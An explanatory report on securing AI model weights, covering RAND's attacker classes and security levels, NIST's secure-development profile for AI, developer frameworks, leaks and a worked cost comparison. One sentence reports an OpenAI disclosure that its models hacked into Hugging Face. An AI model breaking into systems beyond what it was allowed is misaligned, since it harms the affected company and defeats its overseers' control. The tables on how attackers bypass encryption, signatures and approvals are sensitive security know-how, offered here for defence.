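# Compliance frameworks for securing AI model weights

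## Model weights, the threat of theft, and what a compliance framework is

Model weights are the numbers that a neural network acquires during training. To answer a question, a language model converts the text into numbers, performs a long series of multiplications and additions on them using its weights, and converts the result back into text. The program that does this arithmetic is fairly short, and most of what a developer pays for in training ends up in the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, puts the cost of training at hundreds of millions of dollars for leading closed models, whose developers keep the weights to themselves. The weights are stored in ordinary files, and anyone who copies those files and has enough suitable chips can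 run the model without its developer.

A compliance framework is a published set of security requirements and a way to show that an organisation meets them. Banks, hospitals and cloud providers have worked with such frameworks for decades. The main ones were designed for customer records and business software. AI developers now have to adapt them to model weights, which are far larger than most secrets and stay useful to a thief for as long as the model is worth running.

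### How large weights are and where the copies sit

The size of a model's weights is the number of parameters times the bytes per parameter. A model with one trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Developers often store parameters at lower precision to save memory, usually with some loss of quality. The same model takes up 1 terabyte at one byte per parameter and 500 gigabytes at half a byte.

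Two terabytes of weights is still a lot to steal over a network. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) models an attacker who has broken into a server that runs the model and can read the weights, but must send them out through the server's network connection. This is harder than stealing individual customers' data because the weights are much larger, and the analysis assumes that part of a model is worth far less than the whole. Developers can take advantage of this difficulty by capping outbound traffic. Someone with physical access to the machine could avoid it by copying the weights onto a drive, but the threat model excludes that case.

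To protect the weights, a security lead first has to find them, because a model in use exists in many copies. During training, which can take months, the software saves the state of the model at intervals so that a hardware failure does not wipe out the whole run. These checkpoints are larger than the finished model because they also contain running averages that the training algorithm keeps for each weight. A common setup uses 12 bytes per parameter, or 12 terabytes for a trillion parameters. A thief can discard the extra data, and may even find a late checkpoint more useful than the finished model if the developer had not yet trained it to refuse harmful requests.

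After training, the final weights go into central storage and from there to backups, to the researchers who test and adjust the model, and to the inference servers, which answer users' requests. One running copy of a 2-terabyte model needs at least 25 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and a popular service needs many running copies. Some of these copies run in other companies' buildings, because developers rent capacity from cloud companies and sell access through them. The security of the weights then also depends on the cloud company's administrators and repair crews.

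Encryption protects weights in storage and in transit across a network, but ordinarily not while the model is running, because the chip needs the unencrypted numbers to calculate. Confidential computing, which uses hardware to keep data encrypted or isolated from the host machine during processing, is the main proposal for closing that gap. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society what the field needs most, and confidential computing ranked fourth in importance.

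### Theft and tampering

Security specialists distinguish between keeping weights secret (confidentiality) and keeping them unaltered (integrity). RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a list of safeguards from the US research institute, covers both, noting that stolen or altered weights can lead to a replica of the model, worse performance or targeted attacks. Restricting access to the files helps with both problems, while encryption mostly keeps the files secret. The basic tool for integrity is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file that changes if even one bit of the file changes. The developer signs the fingerprint, and a server checks it before loading the weights.

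A developer who discovers tampering can restore a clean copy, though this doesn't undo any harm done in the meantime. But a developer can't disable stolen weights the way a company can cancel a stolen password. Bengio and colleagues similarly note that when a hosting site takes down a model whose weights were deliberately published, this stops many casual users, but everyone who has already downloaded the model keeps it. They think stolen weights would pose similar risks, possibly without any of the mitigations. The thief could remove the safeguards from a model more capable than any that is openly available, and would not face the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that restrain a legitimate developer.

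Anyone can download open-weight models such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, so their weights are no longer confidential. Integrity still matters a good deal, because copies and modified versions circulate widely and users need to know that a file is the one the developer published. Until release, a developer that is still testing whether a model is safe to publish needs to keep its weights secret, just as the developer of a closed model does.

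### The public record

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented thefts of model weights as of December 2025, although intruders had breached leading AI companies in other ways, for instance through Microsoft's email systems. Thefts may still have gone unnoticed or undisclosed, since copying leaves the original in place and victims may prefer to keep quiet.

Model weights have leaked before. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and soon afterwards someone posted the files for anyone to download. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and the company's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Both leaks seem to have come through recipients whom the developer had trusted with a copy, rather than through a break-in.

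The incidents that made news in 2026 came close to the weights through leaked source code, unauthorized access to a model, and a break-in at an AI repository. In March Anthropic accidentally exposed 500,000 lines of source code for its programming tool Claude Code through a packaging error, according to the OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026). In April the company was investigating how a small group from a private online forum had gained access to Mythos, a model it had restricted to 40 large technology firms for fear of helping hackers. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the group came in through a system for outside vendors. Such access lets an intruder use a model only until the company shuts the account. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, a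 repository of AI technology (Fatimah, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, 2026). Much of what Hugging Face hosts is already public, so for those files the worry after a break-in is tampering.

Distillation, which is easy to confuse with weight theft, copies a model's capabilities without access to its weight files. A distiller asks a model a great many questions and trains another model on the answers. In September 2026, the US security agencies NSA, FBI and CISA warned that six China-based firms had done this on an industrial scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Because the questions arrive through the same channel as any customer's, encrypting the weights does not stop distillation, and the developer has to look for suspicious accounts instead.

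Prosecutions have so far concerned documents and conversations. In January 2026, a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft for stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The judge later set aside the espionage convictions because the evidence did not establish that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The trade-secret convictions stood, and in September Ding received a sentence of 12 months less a day, Business Today (2026) reported. In a case that is still unproven, prosecutors have charged a former OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device inside toilet paper behind a television in an executive conference room, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI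 Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*.

The companies themselves expect worse. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and that Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence agencies for roles that monitor its own staff. In its stock-market filing, Anthropic warned of "individuals seeking employment under false identities", who have already targeted the company. On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported security reviews that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below the third of five levels on RAND's scale for weight security, which is enough against criminals but not against governments. Anthropic objects that RAND made the assessments without access to its internal systems. But *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews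 Warn* (Faisal, 2026) notes that Anthropic had already conceded in its August risk report that its safeguards do not cover sophisticated insiders or state attackers with novel methods. The case for protecting weights better therefore rests much more on their value and the admitted weakness of the defences than on past thefts.

### The vocabulary of compliance

The basic unit of a security framework is the *control*, a single technical or organisational safeguard. A familiar example is limiting shared office files to people who need them for their jobs, and regularly reviewing the access list to remove anyone who no longer needs access. RAND's controls for weights include the first part of this example, restricting access by role and privilege.

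A *catalogue* is a long list of controls to choose from, more than any one system needs. The best known is SP 800-53, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government agency that writes technical standards and guidelines. Its control on account management includes a regular review of accounts but leaves the frequency blank. Each organisation fills in this blank, called an *organisation-defined parameter*, for itself. One company may write "every week" and another "every year", and both can meet the control, although the second may take eleven months to notice that an engineer has moved to a project unrelated to the weights.

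A *baseline* is a preselected set of controls for systems of a given sensitivity. NIST publishes three security baselines for SP 800-53, one each for systems where a breach would have a low, moderate or high impact. All three include account management. An *overlay* adapts a baseline to a particular use by adding, removing or specifying controls. An overlay for weights might keep the access review, set the blank to seven days and require two people to approve every new name on the list. A *profile* similarly adapts a framework made up of practices or outcomes. For example, NIST's SP 800-218A is a profile that adapts general guidance on secure software development to AI models.

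An organisation can show that it complies in several ways, which differ in how much they prove. *Self-attestation* is a supplier's own signed statement that it follows a standard, so it is only as reliable as the signer. In an *audit*, somebody examines the evidence. For the access review, an auditor would ask for the written rule and the dated lists from recent reviews, then check that the people removed really lost their access. *Certification* adds a certificate, which an independent body issues based on an audit, for a stated scope and a limited time. The scope needs careful reading because a certificate for a company's customer-facing service can be valid even if it doesn't cover the cluster that trains the company's models.

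Besides NIST, two other organisations matter here. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, writes standards such as ISO/IEC 27001, which covers managing information security. Companies seek certificates against these standards from other organisations, since ISO does not issue them itself. The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a non-profit industry association, publishes sets of controls for cloud services and for AI. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency, a government body that has its own AI security guidance, is also abbreviated CSA.

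Auditing of AI developers is still immature. The people Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked developing protocols for auditing AI companies and systems seventh in importance. Irregular, the firm that employs Gekker and two co-authors, sells such audits, an interest the paper discloses.

### Guidance, contract and law

NIST's publications are by default voluntary for private companies, which face no penalty for ignoring them. They become binding when a customer writes them into a contract. A bank that buys access to a model can require an ISO certificate, and a government agency can make the access review a condition of purchase. A supplier that then skips the review is in breach and may lose the contract or owe damages. But a contract protects what the customer cares about, usually its own data. Stolen weights mainly harm the developer and the public, and the public is not a party to the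 contract.

Law applies to companies whether or not they have agreed to it, and regulators or courts enforce it. Bengio and colleagues found that most efforts to manage the risks of advanced AI remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some practices into legal requirements. Legislators often require "adequate" or "reasonable" security without specifying what those words mean in practice, so companies and courts look to voluntary standards to find out. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it, as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have, can use it to show that they meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act.

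A voluntary standard can also gain legal force through a company's own statements. A supplier may face a fraud claim if it signs a self-attestation for a government customer knowing that nobody has carried out the access reviews the standard calls for, even if no law required it to adopt the standard.

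## Choosing a security level to aim for

Security standards rarely specify which attackers their safeguards should stop. NIST's three baselines rank systems by how much harm a breach would do, whoever causes it. RAND's list of safeguards for deployed models pairs hardware-based encryption of stored weights with the threat of "model theft", but the thief could be a curious student or a foreign intelligence service. A security lead can implement every safeguard on such a list and still not know which attackers the system would stop. Deciding first which attackers to stop determines how strict the later controls must be, including how to fill in the blanks that SP 800-53 leaves to the organisation.

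*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sorts attackers into five classes, called operational capacities (OC1 to OC5), and describes five security levels (SL1 to SL5). A system at a given level can probably stop attackers in the class with the same number. General guides such as the NIST Cybersecurity Framework have moved away from fixed levels and let each organisation set its own requirements. RAND considers this reasonable when a company's security failures mainly hurt the company itself. But stolen weights could harm many other people, and two security teams working separately might reach very different conclusions about how much protection is enough.

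### How RAND built the scale

RAND interviewed 32 experts, though the conclusion of its report gives 31. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. The rest were six national security staff from government, six specialists from the wider security industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier companies, and two experts on insider threats.

With help from experts, RAND compiled 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories that range from software flaws and stolen passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. RAND listed a method if it found evidence that someone had used it against a real system, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several said it had been used in attacks that never became public. Some methods are cheap. For example, a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

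The experts then scored how feasible each method was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). A score estimates the chance that a single operation succeeds against an average technology company with only SL1 security. Some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, so the published scores are RAND's rough summary of opinion, not true averages. RAND generally placed the safeguard against a method in the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 on that method. Eight methods scored 1 for the three weakest classes and higher for OC4 or OC5, so a company concerned only about criminals can ignore them. RAND adjusted the lists after further rounds of consultation, for instance to add backup layers in case one safeguard fails.

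The levels therefore rest on expert judgement. RAND did not test them, for example by having ten professional hackers attack an SL3 system for several months. It describes its lists as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and argued over details of SL3. They disagreed more deeply about SL4 and SL5, the most expensive levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states.

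### The five classes of attacker

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) extends the scale from weights to the research know-how behind them and reprints RAND's definitions of the attackers.

| Class | People and time | Budget | Starting position | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure or access | Hobbyist hackers |
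| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with far fewer resources | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; or an insider's access | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, one year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, intercepted communications | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
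| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built over decades | The few operations that the most capable states care about most |

The budgets cover one operation and exclude what the attacker already has. RAND warns against assuming that a system is safe because breaking into it would require, say, a $500,000 flaw in the Chrome browser. An intelligence agency may have found such a flaw years ago for other purposes and could reuse it at very little cost.

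The classes also describe single attempts, while a valuable target may face many. If a defence stops each attempt with a probability of 99%, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. The most capable states can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, though they spread these over many targets. Such a state can also turn an OC4 attack into an OC5 attack by giving the weights higher priority, so it is hard for a developer to predict which of these top two classes it will face.

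AI has probably made attackers in the lower classes stronger since 2024. In an earlier RAND study, people struggled with practice hacking challenges even with AI help. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a second test of the same challenges with Anthropic's Claude Code. The agent solved each one in under an hour with little guidance, for less than $20 in total. Practice challenges are easier than breaking into a company whose staff are watching for intruders. Still, $1,000 now buys much more hacking skill than when RAND drew up OC1, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the old figures. A security lead should probably treat the scores for OC1 and OC2 as underestimates.

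### What each level requires

Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

**SL1** consists mostly of features that come with modern cloud services and devices, such as multifactor authentication, regular software updates and access logs. RAND considers it enough against only the most trivial attackers.

**SL2** applies good industry practice throughout the company. Weights stay on servers, not laptops, a dedicated system protects the encryption keys, and the security team tracks every copy of the weights on the network. Outside testers must review the defences. RAND does not count insiders as attackers at this level, although it calls them one of the biggest risks to an SL2 system.

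**SL3** adds protection against insiders. Very few employees can access the weights, and they do so through software that lets them run or adjust the model without copying the files. Sensitive actions need more than one person's approval. The company runs a programme to detect insider threats, plants decoys to catch intruders, and sets up two independent layers of security so that one failure does not expose the weights.

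**SL4** rests on the assumption that the attacker has many zero-days, which are software flaws that the vendor does not yet know about. The most important protections therefore move from software into hardware. One of them is a physical limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Confidential computing protects the weights while the model runs. The company also vets its investors, periodically tests its employees' integrity, and has four independent layers of security.

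Under **SL5**, a company keeps weights on a completely isolated network unless they are in production use. It buys hardware and software only from extremely reliable suppliers or makes its own, and has eight independent layers of security. In 2024, RAND judged SL5 impossible at the time and expected developers to need help from the national security community. A later draft standard tries to turn SL5 into specific controls.

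The list of measures for each security level includes existing compliance standards as single entries. SL2 includes NIST's Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF). SL3 includes SP 800-171, NIST's requirements for contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified government information. SL4 includes the High tier of FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services. Each of these levels adds about forty measures to the one below, and complying with FedRAMP High completes only one of those for SL4. Strength in one area also does not make up for a gap in another. For example, excellent encryption elsewhere does not protect the weights if an old backup sits unencrypted on a forgotten server.

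### What developers have promised

Several developers have published frameworks that tie security to what their models can do. Anthropic's has changed the most visibly. In its original policy of September 2023, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards (Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2025). The safeguards came in steps called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. In an October 2024 plan for the third step, Anthropic (2026) listed many of the measures that RAND assigns to SL3, including decoys such as fake model weights and a requirement that several people approve access to the real ones.

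Anthropic put ASL-3 into effect in May 2025. Its measures protect weights against non-state attackers and, according to the company, include two-party authorization and controls on outbound bandwidth. That same month, Anthropic narrowed the list of attackers that ASL-3 has to stop. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees whom a government has recruited or coerced. It now excludes all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated insiders. RAND's OC3 includes insiders as senior as a leading member of the research team, so a developer can meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3.

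A larger change came in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research institute on AI governance, the earlier policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put the required protections in place in time. The company now argues that some commitments make sense only if competitors match them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry:

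| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, for more uses | Security roughly in line with SL4 |
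| Replace the company's whole research staff at competitive cost, or double the pace of AI progress | Research projects on extreme security; AI analysis of records of all critical development work | Security roughly in line with SL4 |

SL4 therefore appears only in the column that Anthropic does not promise to follow on its own. Where it can be confident that other relevant developers are following the recommendations, Anthropic aims to follow them too. If it has or will soon have a model in the last row, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. This promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

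Anthropic also decides for itself when a model has reached a threshold, so a mistaken judgement could lead it to choose the wrong security level. In February 2026 it argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded in *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the company had not adequately supported this claim.

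Other developers' 2025 frameworks varied in how they specified security. Google DeepMind's February framework recommended a RAND level for each dangerous capability, rising to SL4 for a model that could fully automate AI research. OpenAI's April framework used the company's own standards, High and Critical. Meta's February framework committed the company to restricting any model with critical risks to a small number of experts and guarding against theft as far as was technically and commercially practical. xAI's August framework specified defending against a motivated non-state attacker, which is close to the outside groups in OC3. Of the four, a RAND level gives an outside assessor the most to check, because it includes both a description of the attacker and a list of measures.

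*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scores twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%. The median for risk treatment, which includes protection against theft, was 21%. The paper identifies many phrases, such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", that make it hard to tell afterwards whether a company kept its commitments. It also reports that some companies weakened commitments without clear justification.

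These scores measure what companies have written down. A developer with excellent security would score badly if its document were vague, and one with poor security could score well. Anthropic's score predates the February 2026 rewrite. The most recent evidence of companies' actual security is the December 2026 security reviews, which put OpenAI and Anthropic at SL3 at best.

### The dispute over how high to aim

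Higher security levels slow research. At SL3, employees begin to notice the restrictions, and at SL4 the restrictions change how the whole organisation works. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that the experts who wanted strong security mostly accepted that it was expensive, and those who stressed the expense mostly accepted that the threat was real. They disagreed about whether the protection was worth the expense for a particular company. Some cybersecurity specialists doubted the value of physical measures such as soundproofed rooms and shielding against radio signals, while most people from the intelligence community thought these measures essential against states.

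Anthropic has started to measure the cost. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks, the core of SL5, could be feasible within the next one to two years, "when powerful AI may be developed". It also postponed an analysis of their costs from May to September so that staff could work on more ordinary security improvements. By October, Anthropic (2026) had built prototype isolated environments and was running real workloads in them to see how much productivity it would lose. It has not published a figure, and it left out most of the physical security, so the full cost of such a system is still unknown.

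Another argument for aiming lower is that models lose value. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a model that cost $300 million in computing to train would cost about $37.5 million two years later, after three halvings. Stealing the model then would save a thief much less than stealing it when it was new, but only if the thief knows the better algorithms. The lower price also doesn't reduce the harm the model can do. A model that can guide someone through making a pathogen can still do so when it is three years old, and its developer can't recall a stolen copy.

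Anthropic's argument about competitors is harder to dismiss. If a careful developer stops to build better defences while others carry on, it loses influence and the least careful companies set the pace. But the same reasoning gives the leading developer a special duty to protect its weights, because a thief would catch up at once. Keeping the lead is therefore a weak justification for moving fast if a foreign government can steal the weights.

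Some critics consider even SL4 too low. A commenter on *The Checklist*, an essay about what AI safety will require, pointed out that SL4 would withstand a state's routine operations but not its top-priority ones, and that stealing weights capable of transforming the economy would certainly be a top priority. Anthropic's recommendation has the same problem. Anthropic asks developers of models that automate research to show that theft would not help attackers cause a catastrophe, even attackers backed by top-tier states, but estimates that roughly SL4 would be enough. By RAND's definitions, the most determined of those attackers belong to OC5.

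Long lead times are a reason to plan early for a high level. SL4 may require a developer to change how it builds data centres, and some SL5 measures could take years. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise companies that might need the upper levels to begin the slowest items now, such as facilities, staff vetting and checks on suppliers, even if they never complete the rest. Anthropic thinks AI could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, which is before its July 2027 target for completing "a strong majority" of a list of improvements to harden its systems broadly.

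### A worked choice between SL3 and SL4

Imagine a developer whose current model cost $300 million to train. Tests show the model can help people with basic technical training make known biological weapons. The developer expects its next model, due in 18 months, to replace some of the rare experts who could design new weapons.

Choosing a security level begins with asking who would become more dangerous with the stolen weights. For the current model, these are mainly small groups and individuals. They fall into OC1 to OC3, which points to SL3. A large state weapons programme already employs people with the relevant skills, so the weights would make it little more dangerous, though it might want the model for other reasons. The next model could help a state programme too, which points to SL4.

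The numbers in this rough calculation, and those that follow it, are invented. Suppose the chance of theft over the model's useful life is 10% at SL3 and 2% at SL4, and that SL4 costs an extra $400 million. SL4 is worth the money if 0.08 × *L* is greater than $400 million, where *L* is the expected loss from a theft, so the loss has to exceed $5 billion.

If the developer counts only the cost of retraining its model, *L* is $300 million and SL4 saves an expected $24 million. No company would pay $400 million for that. But a theft could also lead to an attack that does $1 trillion of damage to the public. SL4's extra protection works mostly against states, so the case for SL4 depends on how likely a theft by a state is to lead to such an attack, whether by the state or by someone who gets a leaked copy.

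| | Current model | Next model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a theft leads to an attack | 0.1% | 1% |
| Expected public loss from a theft | $1 billion | $10 billion |
| Total loss *L*, with $300 million for retraining | $1.3 billion | $10.3 billion |
| Expected saving from SL4 | $104 million | $824 million |
| Better choice at an extra cost of $400 million | SL3 | SL4 |

The best security level depends on a probability that nobody can measure well and on whose losses the developer counts. If the developer ignores harm to the public, SL3 is the best choice for both models, so a company's own accounts are a poor guide to the level it should choose.

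If SL4 takes three years to build and the next model arrives in 18 months, the model will go without SL4 protection for 18 months even if the developer starts today. Waiting until tests confirm the new capability would extend that gap to three years. The developer should bring its current systems up to SL3, since RAND advises companies to get one level working well before spending heavily on the next, and at the same time order the parts of SL4 with the longest lead times. During the gap, it can delay the next model or keep it in a small isolated environment for a few internal users. A thief will go for the least protected copy, so the developer would have to wait to sell access through a cloud partner until the partner's data centres also meet SL4.

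## Applying NIST's secure software framework to weights

To find controls that reach a chosen security level, many software companies start from NIST's Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF, SP 800-218), which RAND includes among its measures for SL2. NIST wrote the framework for code that people write and can read line by line, but weights are produced by training and can't be read that way. In July 2024, NIST published SP 800-218A, a profile that extends the framework to AI models and their weights.

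### The four groups of practices

Souppaya, Scarfone and Dodson (2022), in *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.1*, sort 19 practices into four groups.

| Group | Aim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare the Organization (PO) | Get people, processes and tools ready | Separate the systems where staff write, build and test software |
| Protect the Software (PS) | Prevent tampering and unauthorized access | Restrict who can read or change code |
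| Produce Well-Secured Software (PW) | Release software with few vulnerabilities | Work out likely attacks while designing the product |
| Respond to Vulnerabilities (RV) | Find and fix the flaws that remain | Trace a flaw to its root cause |

Each practice contains one or more tasks, 42 in total. For example, practice PS.1 is about protecting code, and its only task, PS.1.1, is to store code so that only authorized people and programs can access it. The framework specifies outcomes, so a company can choose its own methods. Souppaya and colleagues suggest some, such as a repository that records who made each change. Each company also defines terms such as "sensitive data" for itself.

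PS.1.1 covers source code, executable programs and configuration files that a company manages like code. A developer could therefore restrict access to its code repository, leave its weights in a storage account that every engineer can read, and still meet the task as written.

### What the AI profile adds

*Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024) keeps the framework's structure and adds six tasks. Four concern training and testing data, one concerns monitoring, and one, PS.1.3, concerns weights. The profile also gives every task a high, medium or low priority.

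Under most tasks, the profile lists items specific to AI. A recommendation (R) is something the organisation should do, a consideration (C) is something it should consider doing, and a note (N) gives further information. PS.1.3.R4, for example, is the fourth recommendation under task PS.1.3. Ten tasks have no such items. For one of these, PO.5.2, on securing developers' computers, a company has to rely on the main framework's suggestions, such as multifactor authentication. For this reason, NIST warns against using the profile without the main framework.

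Seven tasks matter most for weights:

| Task | Priority | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| PW.1.1 | High | Include weight theft when analysing likely attacks |
| PS.1.1 | High | Store weights as securely as code and allow only indirect access |
| PS.1.3 | High | Protect weights from unauthorized access and modification |
| PO.5.1 | High | Separate and protect the systems used in development |
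| PO.5.3 | High | Monitor those systems continuously |
| PS.2.1 | Medium | Provide hashes or signatures so that recipients can check a model |
| PS.3.2 | Medium | Record where a model and its components came from |

NIST offers the priorities as a starting point. They suit a developer that keeps its weights secret, but one that publishes its weights has more reason to put PS.2.1 near the top.

### Naming the thief

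Task PW.1.1 is threat modelling, which means working out who might attack a system, how they would do it, and what in the design would stop them. Booth and colleagues give seven examples of threats to consider, including theft of model weights, poisoned training data, and misconfigured data pipelines.

The profile does not describe who might steal the weights, so a developer has to do that, and RAND's classes of attacker are a useful guide. A developer aiming for SL3 might list a criminal group that steals an engineer's password and a researcher who copies the weights before leaving for a competitor. Encrypting the stored files might stop the criminals if the password does not also give access to the decryption key, but it would do little against a researcher whose job includes loading the model.

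Booth and colleagues suggest updating the analysis for later versions and derivatives of a model. Compressing a model to a quarter of its size, for example, makes it easier to steal.

### Who can reach the weights

Under PS.1.1, a developer should store weights as carefully as code, although not necessarily in the same place. Access should follow the principle of *least privilege*, which gives each person and program only the access their work requires.

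PS.1.1.R4 is much stricter than that principle alone. Its full text is "Permit indirect access only to model weights." An engineer with direct access can open or copy the weights file, while one with indirect access sends a job to a service, which loads the weights, runs the job and returns the result. For example, someone who tests a model on 10,000 questions this way receives the answers but not the file. RAND places a similar arrangement at SL3. The service still has to read the file, so attackers will target the service and the people who administer it.

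PS.1.1.C1 goes further and suggests considering a ban on all human access to weights, which would cover administrators too. But if a storage fault damages a checkpoint three months into a training run, someone may need to examine the file. A company that adopts C1 therefore needs an emergency procedure, and it has to guard that procedure as carefully as the weights, since a thief could fake an emergency.

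Task PS.1.3 adds four recommendations specific to weights and configuration parameters. R1 is to keep the weights and parameters separate from training and testing data. A contractor who labels data does not need the weights, and with separate storage, a stolen contractor password does not give access to both. R3 applies least privilege to weights during development.

R2 calls for continuous monitoring of the weights' integrity and, if the model is closed, their confidentiality. Hashes make integrity fairly easy to monitor, but they cannot reveal that someone has copied a file. The developer has to infer a theft from access logs and network traffic, and may never learn of a theft that left no trace in either.

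R4 is to add further protections in proportion to the risk. Booth and colleagues give five examples, which stop quite different attacks:

| Protection | What it helps against | How an attacker could get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption | A stolen drive or an intercepted copy | Steal the key, or read the weights from memory while the model runs |
| Cryptographic hashes | Unnoticed changes to a file | Replace both the file and the recorded hash |
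| Digital signatures | A substituted file with a new hash | Steal the signing key, or tamper before the developer signs |
| Multi-party authorization | One dishonest employee or one stolen account | Persuade a second person, or find a route that skips approval |
| Air gap (no connection to other networks) | Most remote attacks | Carry the weights out on a drive |

These protections also belong to very different security levels. RAND requires approval from several people for sensitive actions at SL3 and a completely isolated network only at SL5. Because R4 leaves the choice to the developer, a company that considers its risk low could add hashes, do nothing more against theft, and say it follows the recommendation.

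### Separating and watching the systems

PO.5.1 covers the systems on which staff develop software. Souppaya and colleagues suggest dividing the network into segments, restricting connections in and out, and allowing only the internet access that the work needs. The profile extends this protection to systems used for AI training. An attacker who takes over the computer that builds the company's website, for example, should have no route from it to the training cluster.

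Several of the AI recommendations under PO.5.1 close off ways around the access rules. One is to keep sensitive data only in approved locations. Another is to scan continuously for unencrypted secrets, such as a storage password that an engineer has pasted into a training script. Anyone who can read that script can use the password, even if they aren't on the official access list. Booth and colleagues also recommend limiting how heavily people can use a model during development, which would slow an employee who tries to distil it.

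PO.5.3, one of the profile's new tasks, covers continuous monitoring of the systems that hold weights. Monitoring tools should raise an alert when activity involving a model passes a risk threshold that the company sets. Suppose an account that runs tests normally reads 5 gigabytes a day, and one night it starts reading hundreds of gigabytes from the checkpoint store. A threshold of 50 gigabytes a day would catch this but miss a thief who takes 10 gigabytes a day. A threshold low enough to catch that thief might produce so many false alarms that staff begin to ignore them.

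An alert also has to arrive early enough for someone to stop the theft. Copying 2 terabytes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 27 minutes. If the person on call needs an hour to respond, monitoring will record the theft but not prevent it. Neither task includes a cap on how much data can leave.

### Signing weights and tracing their history

PS.2.1 is to give recipients a way to check that software is genuine. Booth and colleagues recommend hashes or digital signatures for a model and its components, and signatures for changes to the model. A model-signing tool does this in four steps:

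1. The tool computes a hash of each file, since developers usually split a large model across many files.
2. It writes the names and hashes into a list, called a manifest, so that nobody can remove or swap a file unnoticed.
3. The developer signs the manifest with a private key.
4. Before loading the model, a server recomputes the hashes and checks the signature with the matching public key. If anything differs, the server refuses to load the files.

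The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a free tool for signing models in April 2025. A developer can sign with its own keys or through Sigstore, a service that links each signature to an identity and records it in a public log. The log helps a developer notice signatures someone else has made in its name. It also shows the public when the developer has signed something, so a company with an unannounced model may prefer its own keys.

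Checking a signature takes little time compared with training. At 5 gigabytes per second, a server needs about seven minutes to read and hash 2 terabytes. Protecting the signing key is harder, because a thief who has it can make altered weights look genuine. Souppaya and colleagues suggest periodic reviews of how a company protects, replaces and revokes its keys.

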